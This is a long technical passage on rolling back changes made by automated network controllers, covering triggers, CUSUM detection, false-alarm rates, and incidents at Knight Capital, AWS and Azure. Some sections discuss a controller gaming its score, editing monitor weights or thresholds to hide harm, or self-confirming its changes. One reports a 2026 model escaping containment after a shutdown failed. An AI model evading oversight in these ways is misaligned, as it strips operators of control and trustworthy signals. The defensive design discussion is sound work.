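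Storage for settings is usually cheap, and the system needs only one copy of each model version. Restoring a saved state is the larger problem. The older the state, the more good changes it discards and the less likely it is to suit current software and demand, and staff must decide during an outage how far back to go. Microsoft reduced some of this difficulty for its own critical services by running them on a separate fleet of servers with a day-old configuration. If the main fleet fails, traffic can move to servers that are already running the older state.

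### A fixed reference state

The system can use old generations to reverse drift, but not to detect it. To detect drift, it needs a fixed reference state, a saved configuration that it never replaces automatically. If the network may perform at most 5% worse than the reference, the promotion test accepts the first five steps in the example, which together cause a 4.9% loss, and rejects the sixth.

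Comparing with a fixed reference also makes a decline easier to measure. When measurement errors are random and independent, the number of measurements needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. A test that compares only neighbouring states has to detect a 1% step, which takes about 330 times as many measurements as detecting the whole 18% loss.

The comparison is fair only if conditions are similar. If traffic grows by 10%, delays may rise under any settings, and a sound controller could fail the 5% limit. The operator can run the current configuration and the reference side by side in a simulator, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is. A service that can split its traffic can keep a small share on the reference settings, as in the 5–10% trials AWS recommends for new agent versions. Customers in that share miss any improvements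 made since the reference was saved.

Replacing the reference requires approval from someone who did not propose the new configuration and who can see measurements the controller cannot alter. These reviews take staff time. If they are too rare, the reference no longer matches the equipment and becomes unsafe to restore. Reviewers who see a new replacement every day may start approving them without much thought, and the reference can then drift away from a state known to be good.

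### Test restores

A good saved state can still fail to load. Someone may have changed a password or removed an old software version, or the restore procedure may contain a defect like the one that invalidated Front Door's cache. AWS recommends practising rollback every quarter and aiming to restore an agent's behaviour in under five minutes. Since late 2025, Microsoft has run recurring Front Door drills in which engineers crash the servers' main process in test environments and check that recovery finishes on time.

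If a change breaks the restore procedure once a year on average, at random, and every fault is found and fixed at the next test, the procedure is broken about 12% of the time with quarterly tests and 4% with monthly tests. These figures assume that the test resembles a real recovery. On Front Door, a drill that restarted healthy servers with their caches intact would have measured a recovery time of about an hour and missed the defect that extended it to 4.5 hours.

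Realistic tests cost more because they need staff and either spare equipment that matches the live system or a planned interruption to part of it. For the 40-link network, an operator could restore the saved state to a laboratory copy every month. Each quarter, the operator could also restore it to a few live links at a quiet hour, when the remaining links can carry the traffic if the restore fails.

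## Detecting that a change has done harm

A saved state is useful only if the system restores it in time. In the 40-link network, detection takes 8 of the 10 minutes in the exposure window, so the trigger (the rule that starts a rollback) largely determines how much damage a bad change can do. It also determines how many good changes the system undoes, since any trigger sometimes fires when nothing is wrong.

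### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Fires when | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed check before commit | A proposal breaks a rule or fails a test | A fault the tests don't cover | A rule that is too strict |
| Breached service target | Performance falls below a stated level | Harm that stays within the target | A surge in demand |
| Comparison with a control group | The changed part does worse than an unchanged part | Harm that spreads to both parts | A chance difference between the parts |
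| Missing confirmation | No approval arrives by a deadline | A fault that appears after approval | A monitor that crashes |

A check before commit is the least disruptive trigger, because a rejected change never reaches the live system and so needs no rollback. Network engineers have tools that check whether a proposed configuration would cut off any destination, and these could form part of the verification wall that Bilal and colleagues propose. The payments company Stripe (2024) runs about 1.4 million tests on each software change before releasing it. But tests find only the faults their designers anticipated, and the data behind the Azure outage of 29 October passed every check.

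A service target measures something customers notice, but missing it is little evidence of the cause. If the target for delay is 50 milliseconds and the normal delay is 20, a change that doubles the delay doesn't breach the target. A busy evening might, even if the controller has changed nothing. The messaging company Slack tested its rollback trigger before relying on it. According to Slack's *Deploy Safety*, engineers spent one quarter building automatic monitoring for the company's main server software. They spent another using alerts and manual rollbacks to check that the alarms matched real harm to customers. They automated the rollbacks only after that, and many of the automatic rollbacks kept customer impact below 10 minutes.

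A control group helps to distinguish the effects of a harmful change from those of high demand. The operator applies the change to a small part of the system (a canary) and compares it with a part that keeps the old settings. High demand slows both parts, so the operator judges the change only by the difference between them. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes working without a control group. The company, which processes food orders, used to send all its customer traffic to each new version at once, and engineers had to find and reverse faulty versions by hand. Stripe starts each change on a single machine, then widens it to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic. If monitoring finds an anomaly at any stage, the system sends traffic back to machines running a known-good version.

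Stripe inspects 55,000 metrics at each stage, so false alarms are likely. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 3.5 of them will be more than four standard deviations from their averages at each inspection by chance alone. A trigger that uses this many metrics has to fire only when several deviate at once or when one deviates by a larger amount.

A smaller canary takes longer to detect a fault. Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail and a change doubles that rate. Detecting the increase nine times in ten, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, takes about 14,000 requests to the canary. If the service handles 1,000 requests a second, a canary that receives 0.5% of traffic takes 47 minutes to reach that number, and one that receives 5% takes less than 5 minutes. Both expose the same number of requests to the fault, so the smaller canary only delays detection. A small canary is useful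 for severe faults, which take very little data to detect.

Control groups work less well when the parts of a system affect each other. If the controller diverts traffic from 10 trial links, some of it moves to the 30 control links and slows them down, which makes the change look better than it is.

### When no confirmation arrives

Network equipment has long had a trigger that doesn't depend on detecting harm. NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network devices that became the standard RFC 6241 in 2011, calls it a confirmed commit:

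1. The operator sends a change that needs confirmation, along with a deadline.
2. The device applies the change, keeps the old configuration and starts a timer.
3. The operator, or a monitoring program, checks that the device still responds and that the service is healthy.
4. If all is well, the operator sends a second commit, which makes the change permanent.
5. If the deadline passes without a second commit, the device restores the old configuration by itself.

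The last step is mandatory, according to the text of the standard in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013). On Juniper routers, the deadline is 10 minutes unless the operator sets another, according to the company's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*.

Rolling back a change unless the operator confirms it by a deadline works even when the change cuts the operator off from the router. The router already holds the old configuration and the timer, so if no confirmation arrives, it rolls itself back and access returns soon after the deadline. A monitor elsewhere may detect the fault, but its rollback command can't reach the router.

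The device normally restores the old configuration early if the session that sent the change ends. The standard's original text, given in another entry of the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, also requires this if the device restarts before the deadline. An operator can turn off the session rule by marking the commit as persistent. Kent (2019) explains in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* that only the timer or an explicit cancellation then reverses the change. A persistent commit suits a change that breaks the connection even when it succeeds, such as giving the router a new address, because the operator can reconnect and confirm it.

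A learned controller should not confirm its own changes. In NETCONF the confirmation is an ordinary commit, so a controller that commits every minute could make each change permanent by sending the next commit. A separate monitor should confirm changes, and only after its own tests pass. The deadline for confirmation must also be longer than the time it takes to detect harm. In the 40-link network, the default deadline leaves only 2 minutes to spare.

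A safeguard that acts only on command can fail if the command has no effect. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a monitor at OpenAI raised an alert about a model within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A run that stops unless a monitor keeps renewing its permission would not need a shutdown command to end it, though the mechanism that enforces the permission could still fail.

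### Adding up small signs of harm

Many harmful changes make a system only slightly worse, and a fixed threshold is slow to detect them. Suppose the delay on a link averages 20 milliseconds, and readings taken once a minute have a standard deviation of 2. An alarm set at 26 milliseconds goes off by chance about every 12 hours. If a change raises the average to 22, the alarm takes an average of 44 minutes to sound.

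The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations instead:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the latest reading, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance, usually half the increase the operator wants to detect. The sum S starts at 0, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold h. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps a run of good readings from making S negative, which would hide later harm.

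To detect a rise of 2 milliseconds, the operator sets k to 1, so each reading adds its excess over 21 to a running sum. The readings 21, 23, 22, 24, 23 and 22 produce sums of 0, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9. With h set to 8, the sixth reading sets off the alarm because the sum now exceeds h, although no reading comes close to 26.

Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The figures below come from a standard approximation that treats the readings as independent and normally distributed.

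| Threshold h | Average time to detect a 2 ms rise | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 8 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 12 ms | 12 minutes | 43 hours |
| 16 ms | 16 minutes | 13 days |
| 20 ms | 20 minutes | 98 days |

Adding 4 milliseconds to h lengthens the detection time by 4 minutes and makes false alarms more than seven times rarer. When h is set to give a false alarm every 12 hours, the same rate as the fixed threshold, CUSUM detects the rise in about 10 minutes, while the fixed threshold takes 44. CUSUM detects larger rises sooner. With h at 8, a rise of 6 milliseconds sets off the alarm in about 2 minutes.

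The table covers a single link. If the operator runs the test on all 40 links with h at 16, a false alarm occurs somewhere about every 8 hours instead of every 13 days. Real readings are also correlated, since a busy quarter of an hour raises several in a row, which makes false alarms more frequent. Replacing the constant μ with a forecast for the time of day partly solves this problem.

The operator shouldn't reset the sum after each commit. If they did, with one change a minute, the sum would never contain more than one reading, and the test would lose its advantage over a fixed threshold. But when the sum runs across several commits, the operator can't tell from it which of them did the harm.

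### How many rollbacks are justified

A trigger that rarely misjudges a change can still be wrong half the times it fires. If the controller makes one change every 10 minutes, it makes 144 a day. Suppose 1% of these are harmful, and the trigger fires for 95% of the harmful changes and 1% of the harmless ones. An average day then has

- 144 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 1.37 justified rollbacks
- 144 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.43 unjustified rollbacks

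Only 49% of the rollbacks are justified. In general, if p is the share of changes that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the justified share is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| Case | Share of rollbacks justified |
|---|---|
| 1% harmful, 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 49% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 50% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 91% |
| Harmful changes fall to 0.1% | 9% |

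Better detection barely affects the result, because harmless changes outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The last row implies that as a controller improves, a larger share of its rollbacks are mistakes, although the total number of rollbacks falls.

When half of rollbacks are justified, automatic rollback is worthwhile if leaving a harmful change in place would do more damage than a needless rollback. When only 9% are justified, leaving the change in place would have to do more than ten times as much damage. That is often true of a network, where a needless rollback may give up a slight reduction in delay, while a missed fault may cut off customers. It may not be true of a machine that wears a little each time it restarts.

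### False alarms in operation

Gandalf, a system that monitors software updates across Microsoft's Azure cloud, had far fewer false alarms than the example assumes. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's first 18 months of operation. The system checked updates written by engineers, not changes from a learned controller, but the statistical problem was the same, because Azure had more than 300 deployments a day and frequent hardware and network faults unrelated to any of them.

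Gandalf uses the previous 30 days to forecast the number of each type of fault, and flags a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. Its fast analysis covers the hour before and after each deployment and reaches a decision in about 5 minutes. A slower analysis takes about 3 hours and covers 30 days to detect delayed faults. One such fault surfaced more than 32 hours after the deployment.

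Gandalf checked more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage Azure's customers and machines. It raised 39 alarms, of which 37 (95%) were correct, and missed 2 real faults. The 2 false alarms affected about 0.17% of harmless deployments. With that false-alarm rate and Gandalf's detection rate, 85% of the rollbacks in the 144-change example would be justified.

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf's recall, the share of real faults it caught, was 99.8%, but their counts of 37 faults caught and 2 missed give 95%. The higher figure is close to the share of all 1,200 deployments that were not missed faults, which is a much easier standard.

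The Gandalf paper reports that, for software on the machines that run customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures over eight months of 2018, with 92.4% of its alarms correct and a recall of 100%. Here, 100% recall means only that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf could have missed smaller faults.

Engineers sometimes overruled correct alarms. In one case, Gandalf blocked an update because another component had started to fail. The update's team considered the failures unrelated, and the release manager asked to bypass the block. When Gandalf blocked the update again in the next group of regions, the team investigated and found that its update was at fault. Frequent false alarms make such mistakes more likely, because staff learn to disregard the monitor. The 2020 paper describes Gandalf as stopping bad updates, and Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment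 with AIOps* describes it as also helping engineers decide whether to roll back.

According to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases (18%), while staying available more than 99.999% of the time. These rollbacks are hard to interpret because, as paddo points out, Stripe has not said how many were false alarms.

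The number of rollbacks alone is not enough to determine how many were justified. If the detector caught 95% of harmful releases and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, 1,100 rollbacks would mean that about 18.5% of releases were harmful and that 96% of the rollbacks were justified. But if only 1% of releases were harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to be nearly 18%, and just 5% of the rollbacks would be justified. Stripe's high availability is consistent with both cases, because its staged releases limit the disruption from a needless rollback.

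Stripe's letter reports that on 8 February 2024 a faulty change reached 1% of its most critical traffic, and payments failed for six minutes. The three worst-affected customers lost 39, 15 and 12 payments. The earlier stages of the release had missed the fault, but the small share of traffic limited the harm. Stripe's job advertisement *Staff Software Engineer, Deployment Platform* lists extending anomaly detection to earlier stages of a release among the team's current projects.

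### Finding the harmful change among several

An alarm shows that performance has fallen, but not which change to undo. In the 40-link network, eight changes may have gone through by the time monitoring detects a fault. Reverting all eight takes 2 minutes and discards up to seven good ones. Reverting them one at a time could take 70 minutes, at about 10 minutes per change, because the operator must wait after each one to see whether the network recovers.

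When any of eight recent changes could have caused the harm, halving the candidates is quicker than reverting them one at a time. The operator reverts four changes, checks for recovery, and continues with whichever four must contain the harmful one. Three rounds identify it in about 30 minutes. This method assumes that one change is responsible and that the operator can revert each without the others. It fails if two changes are harmless separately but overload a link together. When customers are losing service, reverting all the changes and investigating afterwards does less harm than any search. Spacing changes further apart leaves fewer candidates to search.

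Gandalf uses the order of events on many servers. A fault counts against every update the server received shortly before it, and in favour of every update the server received shortly after it. For a single period, the score that Li and colleagues use reduces to

log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

where P is the number of faults after the update and B the number before it. An update with 30 faults after it and 2 before scores log(29/3), or 2.3. One with 30 after and 14 before scores log(17/15), or 0.1, since the faults were already common. The full method gives more weight to faults that follow an update closely, and ignores an update if too few of the affected servers had received it. Gandalf then blames the update with the highest score.

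The method can still attribute a failure to the wrong update. One faulty update deleted a folder without causing any immediate failure. A later update to customers' operating systems failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf identified that later update as the cause. Reverting it might have stopped the failures, but it would not have restored the folder.

The score also needs many servers that receive the same updates at different times. A controller that adjusts the traffic on one link makes that change once, so there is no pattern across machines to compare.

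The cells in a self-organizing mobile network adjust their own settings, such as transmission power and antenna angle. A change in one cell can affect its neighbours, so a monitor has to watch an area around each changed cell. If two of these areas overlap and performance falls in the cells they share, either change could be responsible, and undoing both might discard a good one.

The system can choose among the suspect changes by undoing them in turns, never undoing two changes with overlapping areas in the same turn. Suppose change B's area overlaps those of A and C, but A and C are far apart. The system can undo A and C together, then check the cells each shares with B. If those cells have recovered, B stays in place.

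This approach avoids undoing good changes but leaves some harmful ones in place for longer. It also requires a reliable estimate of how far the effects of each change reach. On the 40-link network, moving traffic off one link may affect links on the other side. If the areas that the changes affect all overlap one another, the method has to search through the changes one at a time.

### Keeping the measurements independent

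None of these triggers protects the system if the controller produces the signals used to judge it. When a controller reports its own success, a single fault, such as a bad sensor, can make it wrong about both the network and its own performance. A controller may also raise its score without improving the service, as the 5G energy controller could. Bilal and colleagues list compromised operational evidence among the threats to AI-run operations, and argue that greater autonomy requires safeguards enforced by something other than the agent.

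The trigger's settings, as well as its data, have to be independent of the controller. Gandalf lets developers give each type of fault a weight from 0 to 100, and a weight of 0 makes it ignore that fault. This is useful during an operating system update, when servers are supposed to restart. But a controller that could edit these weights could hide the harm it causes. Similarly, a controller that could raise μ or h in CUSUM could delay the alarm.

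In the 40-link network, the operator could measure delay and data loss by sending test traffic between machines that the controller cannot configure. The test traffic should look like customers' traffic, or the controller could improve the measurements by giving the test traffic priority. The operator could also monitor customers' failed connections.

The monitor also needs a rule for missing data. Gandalf missed two faults among the regional deployments, one because the logs were incomplete and the other because it produced only general timeout errors, which did not point to the faulty component. If a link stops reporting after a change, the monitor should withhold confirmation until the measurements return, because a change that disables monitoring would otherwise look harmless.

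## Carrying out the rollback

When a trigger fires, the rollback software carries out six steps. The table shows one way to divide the 40-link network's 2 minutes among them.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Stop new commits | 5 seconds |
| Choose the state to restore | 5 seconds |
| Check that state against present conditions | 20 seconds |
| Apply it in a safe order | 60 seconds |
| Confirm that the network is healthy | 30 seconds |
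| Keep commits stopped until a person or a rule releases them | After the 2 minutes |

If the rollback took 20 minutes instead, the exposure window would grow from 10 minutes to 28. The resulting harm depends on whether the controller keeps committing changes in the meantime. The next table uses the earlier worst case, in which every change misplaces another 5% of the traffic.

| | Most traffic moved | Accumulated harm (percent-minutes) |
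|---|---|---|
| 2-minute rollback, commits continue | 50% | 275 |
| 2-minute rollback, commits stop at the alarm | 40% | 260 |
| 20-minute rollback, commits continue | 100% | 1,850 |
| 20-minute rollback, commits stop at the alarm | 40% | 980 |

Stopping commits makes little difference to the harm during a fast rollback but nearly halves it during a slow one. Even with commits stopped, the slow rollback involves almost four times as much harm as the fast one, because eight bad changes stay in place for 18 minutes longer. Some real rollbacks are even slower. For example, Azure Front Door's servers took 4.5 hours to reload their configurations.

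### Stopping new commits

The stop should act at the verification wall, where it works even if the controller ignores instructions. Engineers also have to build it in advance because, as paddo points out, adding an off switch during an outage takes a deployment, which the operator is trying to avoid.

The operator can stop the whole controller or only part of it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists narrowing an agent's permissions as an alternative to pausing it. In the 40-link network, a partial stop would block changes to the slow links and let the controller keep adjusting the rest. But traffic it moves could end up on the links under repair, and a fault in the controller probably affects its other decisions too. Stopping the whole controller during a 2-minute rollback prevents only two changes, so it is the better default.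 A partial stop makes more sense when a rollback takes hours.

Blocking new proposals does not stop commits already under way. The software has to wait for these to finish, cancel them, or make sure the equipment rejects any that arrive late.

### Choosing and checking the target

Restoring the whole system brings back a combination of settings that has already run and passed its soak. Restoring only the affected part keeps good changes elsewhere, but the resulting mixture of old and new settings may never have run before and may not even be valid. For example, the 40 traffic shares must add up to 100%. If the controller moved 5% of traffic from one link to another, restoring only the first link brings the total to 105%. A partial rollback therefore has to restore both links involved in each move.

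The software can fetch the saved state from a central store or use the routers' local copies, which remain available if the store fails but may differ in age between routers. A reasonable rule is to try the central store for a few seconds and, if it doesn't respond, use the local copies as long as neighbouring routers hold the same version.

Next, the software compares present conditions with the traffic range and equipment list stored with the saved state. If they don't match, it should try another saved state, and call a person if two or three saved states fail this check. A 20-second check is worthwhile because it can prevent a second failure and, with 40% of the traffic misplaced, adds only about 13 percent-minutes of harm.

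### Knight Capital

In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital made a failure worse by restoring old software without such a check. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened. Knight's system used fixed rules, not a learned model.

Knight had eight servers that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For a new trading programme starting on 1 August, it wrote code that responded to a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. The same flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted completed trades and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled.

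A technician installing the new code in late July missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, on which Knight lost more than $460 million.

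While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This restored software that had run without trouble until a few days earlier. But flagged orders were still coming in, and the old code responded to the flag by running Power Peg, so the fault now affected all eight servers. The SEC found that the removal "worsened the problem" but did not estimate how much of the loss it caused.

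The old software had been safe only because no orders carried the flag. If staff had sent one flagged order to an isolated server running that software, they would have seen the fault before spreading it. A check of a saved state should therefore use a sample of current inputs, including their formats and flags, and the current volume of traffic.

Knight also skipped the first step of the procedure. Its system kept trading while staff searched for the cause, and the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that named the Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

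### Applying the old settings in a safe order

A rollback should normally undo changes in reverse order, as a saga does. If the controller moved traffic off a link and then switched the link off, the rollback must switch the link back on before moving the traffic back. Cloudflare's *Rollback support now available in Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that applies this order automatically, gives each compensating action its own time limit and retries, and reports the outcome.

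The sequence of a rollback also matters when one part of a system writes data that another part reads. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* advises upgrading the readers of a new format before the writers, and rolling back the writers before the readers. Knight did the opposite on 1 August when it reverted the servers that read the flag while customers' orders still carried it.

Even a change to one number can make a gradual rollback unsafe. In an example from AWS, two servers send each other a signal every 5 seconds to show that they are running, and each closes the connection if no signal arrives in time. Suppose a controller lengthens the interval to 10 seconds and the operator then rolls the change back one server at a time. The restored servers need a signal every 5 seconds to keep a connection open, but the others still send one every 10, so the restored servers close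 working connections.

AWS avoids this by splitting such a change into two phases. It first updates every server to tolerate the longer interval, and the servers start using it only after that. Each phase can be rolled back safely, but not both at once. AWS usually waits a few days between phases to make sure it won't need the older version. A controller that can change such settings needs the same two phases, and the list of saved states should mark those no longer safe to restore directly.

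A rollback can be almost instant if the old and new settings are both loaded. DynamoDB, a large AWS database service, uses this method for its entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. AWS builds a complete new set of records beside the old one, tests it, and then switches to it by changing a single pointer. Craig Howard, an AWS engineer, said in a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* that a rollback only requires changing that pointer back.

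An instant rollback avoids running old and new settings together, but it exposes every customer at once if the restored settings are bad. The 40-link network could restore its settings in four groups of 15 seconds each, with both ends of every move in the same group. If the first group got worse, most of the network would not yet have changed. When 40% of the traffic is misplaced, staging adds at most 37 percent-minutes of harm compared with a 5-second switch. It is worth that delay unless customers have lost service completely.

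### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB's quick rollback method did not help on 19 October 2025, when its DNS automation removed every address for the service in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two kinds of program. A Planner regularly produced plans that divided traffic among the service's load balancers. Three Enactors in separate locations each picked up the latest plan and applied it to one DNS name after another. Before starting, each Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

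That night, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it worked through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them to every name. The slow Enactor then reached the region's main name and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had passed its check long before, when its plan was still the newest.

Meanwhile, the faster Enactor had started a clean-up that deleted plans many generations old. The clean-up deleted the plan the slow Enactor had just applied, so the main name no longer led to any address. Because the active plan was missing, no Enactor could apply another, and staff had to repair the records by hand.

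The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified DNS as the cause 50 minutes later and restored the records at 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again by 2:40, as old answers expired from their computers' caches. According to Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a summary of Howard's talk, staff spent 15 minutes searching the alerts for the one that identified the underlying problem. The plans also had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which made the sequence of events harder to follow.

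To prevent this kind of failure, each plan needs a sequence number, and the system must compare numbers at the moment it writes the plan. DynamoDB's Enactors already began each batch of DNS changes by deleting and recreating a lock record, and the whole batch failed if that record had changed. A record holding the current plan's number could work the same way, so a late plan would fail instead of overwriting a newer one.

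A rule that rejects old plans would also block a rollback. The simplest solution is to reissue the old settings under a new number. If plan 120 is harmful and plan 96 was good, the operator issues plan 121 with the contents of plan 96. Equipment can then reject every plan numbered below 121, including any commit from before the rollback that arrives late. Immediately before deleting anything, clean-up software needs to check which plan is in use, and it should never delete a known good state.

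Restoring DynamoDB did not end the outage. AWS's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, manages its physical servers through leases that need regular renewal. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unavailable. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management system's machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

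Automatic failover, another safeguard, then took healthy capacity out of service. EC2 had a backlog of network settings to send out, so some new machines joined load balancers before their connections worked. Health checks alternated between failing and passing, which triggered the failover. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, but the capacity returned only after engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36.

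AWS afterwards disabled the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault and added protection against incorrect plans. It also announced plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and to slow incoming work in EC2's network system based on the length of the queue. The load balancer limit restricts the total effect of automated actions, which a limit on only the number of actions would not do.

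### Confirming health and holding commits

Thirty seconds is enough to confirm that every router in the 40-link network responds and runs the restored version, and that no link is overloaded. This check has to cover every device. Some deployment tools report success once a minimum number of machines are healthy. With that minimum set to seven, such a tool would have reported success at Knight despite the missed server.

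The short check cannot confirm that a small rise in delay has gone away. The CUSUM test described earlier needs about 8 minutes to detect a rise of 2 milliseconds, so commits should stay stopped for at least that long after the rollback. If the network is still unhealthy, the software can try another saved state, but it needs a limit on attempts so that it doesn't keep switching between bad states.

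The stop should also stay in force when the controller restarts, or a crash could lift it by accident. Proposals that were waiting when the rollback began should be discarded, because the controller based them on settings that no longer apply. Releasing them together could also create a backlog like the one at EC2.

### Keeping legitimate changes

In the network, restoring a state that has completed a 6-hour soak discards 360 of the controller's changes. The controller can redo the useful ones once it is running. Changes requested by staff or customers during those hours are harder to replace, because there may be no one who remembers them all.

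Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, solved this problem for an e-mail server with a method they called "rewind, repair, replay":

1. Rewind restores all stored data, including the operating system, to a point before the damage.
2. Repair lets the operator fix the fault in any way, such as by correcting a setting or replacing the mail software.
3. Replay carries out the users' requests again on the repaired system.

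A separate program in front of the server logged each request before the server processed it. The log recorded what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the server did in response. If a faulty filter had thrown away incoming mail, replaying the log would deliver it correctly, whereas replaying a log of the server's changes would repeat the error.

Replay can contradict something people have already seen. A corrected spam filter, for example, might remove a message that its recipient has read. The system compares the result of each replayed request with the original and puts a note in the user's mailbox to explain any important difference. If the server has already sent the sender a failure notice, replay does not deliver the message, because the sender may have acted on the notice. The system delays failure notices, typically by 4 hours, to leave time for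 repairs.

New requests also arrive during the rollback. Brown and Patterson's system held incoming mail until the rollback was over and let users read but not change their mailboxes. The network could similarly queue customers' requests while keeping its monitoring pages available.

In tests with 10,000 simulated users, the rewind took 590 seconds because the software copied files from the old snapshot. The storage device's built-in restore took 8 seconds but erased all later snapshots, so the operator could not reverse a mistaken rollback. The logs used about 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users, so a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of requests from all 10,000 users.

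Replay handled 8.8 requests a second, only 1.3 times the peak arrival rate of 6.7. Half an hour of peak requests would take 23 minutes to replay. If new requests kept arriving at the peak rate and had to wait behind the old ones, clearing the queue would take 96 minutes, because it would shrink by only 2.1 requests a second. A replay system therefore needs to process requests much faster than they arrive to be useful on a busy service.

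For the 40-link network, the log should record what each user requested rather than the settings chosen to meet the request. Suppose a hospital asks for 2 gigabits a second with a delay below 30 milliseconds, and the controller responds by changing the shares of three links. Replaying those changes would restore a decision made by the suspect controller. If the log contains the hospital's request instead, staff or a simple rule can find a way to meet it from the restored state. Replay should leave out changes that the controller started on its own.

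The order of replay matters for some requests. If one request sets a link's share to 20% and another sets it to 30%, the link ends up with whichever share was set last. Moving 5% between two links and 3% between two others gives the same result in either order. Brown and Patterson's system ran independent requests like these in parallel and kept the others in their original order.

An AI controller's memory raises a similar problem, because rewinding it removes what the controller learned from the failure as well as the false measurement behind it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's memory and files to the same point, then adds a summary of the failed attempt. In tests of two models on 82 engineering tasks, agents completed more tasks with this method than by continuing from the damaged state or restarting with notes. But the agent chose when to rewind and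 wrote the summary. If a controller may be compromised, an independent monitor should do both, because the controller's own summary could carry the fault into the restored memory.

### Rehearsing a rollback

Before releasing a software change, AWS tests both installing it and rolling it back. Engineers install the new version on about half of a test system's servers, then on all of them, and then roll it back in the same stages. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once. Two earlier AWS test systems missed faults because old and new versions never ran together. One had a single server for each service, and the other updated all its servers at once.

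A rollback can also leave a system in a different state from the one it started in. *Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022, quoted in Willison, 2022) describes guarding against this by deliberately rolling software back before each deployment and then testing its functions. These rehearsals covered new versions of software, whereas the 2025 outage began with a routine update to a DNS plan.

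Surfing Complexity reports that AWS built a formal model of the plan system after the outage and found that changes made after the original design had introduced the race between Enactors. A rehearsal therefore has to be repeated when the rollback software or anything it depends on changes.

A useful rehearsal also includes failures that would complicate a real rollback. In a laboratory copy of the 40-link network, engineers could delay one router's commit by ten minutes and check that the router rejects the late commit after the rollback. They could also leave one router out of the restore to see whether the health check detects the omission, or disconnect the central store to test the local copies.

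The most important measurement is the time from the alarm until the system is confirmed healthy, broken down by step. The slowest run matters more than the average because it shows how long the exposure can last in a bad case. Engineers should also count the devices that did not reach the target version, the customer requests missing after replay, and the steps that needed a person.

A few successful rehearsals are weak evidence that a rollback procedure is reliable. A procedure that fails 53% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding four times in a row, so a year of successful quarterly tests rules out only failure rates above about 53% with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, 24 successes rule out failure rates above 12%, and 100 rule out rates above 3%. Reaching 100 is practical only if the rehearsal runs automatically on a test copy.

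Rehearsing on live equipment is itself risky. In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist.

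## Deciding when the controller may act again

A rollback restores the network's settings but does not repair the controller, so a flawed model or faulty sensor will probably lead to the same proposal when the controller restarts.

Suppose the controller of the 40-link network makes one bad change that misplaces 5% of the traffic, and all its other changes are harmless. If it repeats the bad change whenever it returns, the network goes through an 18-minute cycle:

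1. At minute 0 the controller commits the bad change.
2. At minute 8 monitoring detects the harm and the system stops commits.
3. At minute 10 the rollback ends. Commits stay stopped for 8 more minutes while monitoring confirms that the network has recovered.
4. At minute 18 the controller resumes and commits the same change.

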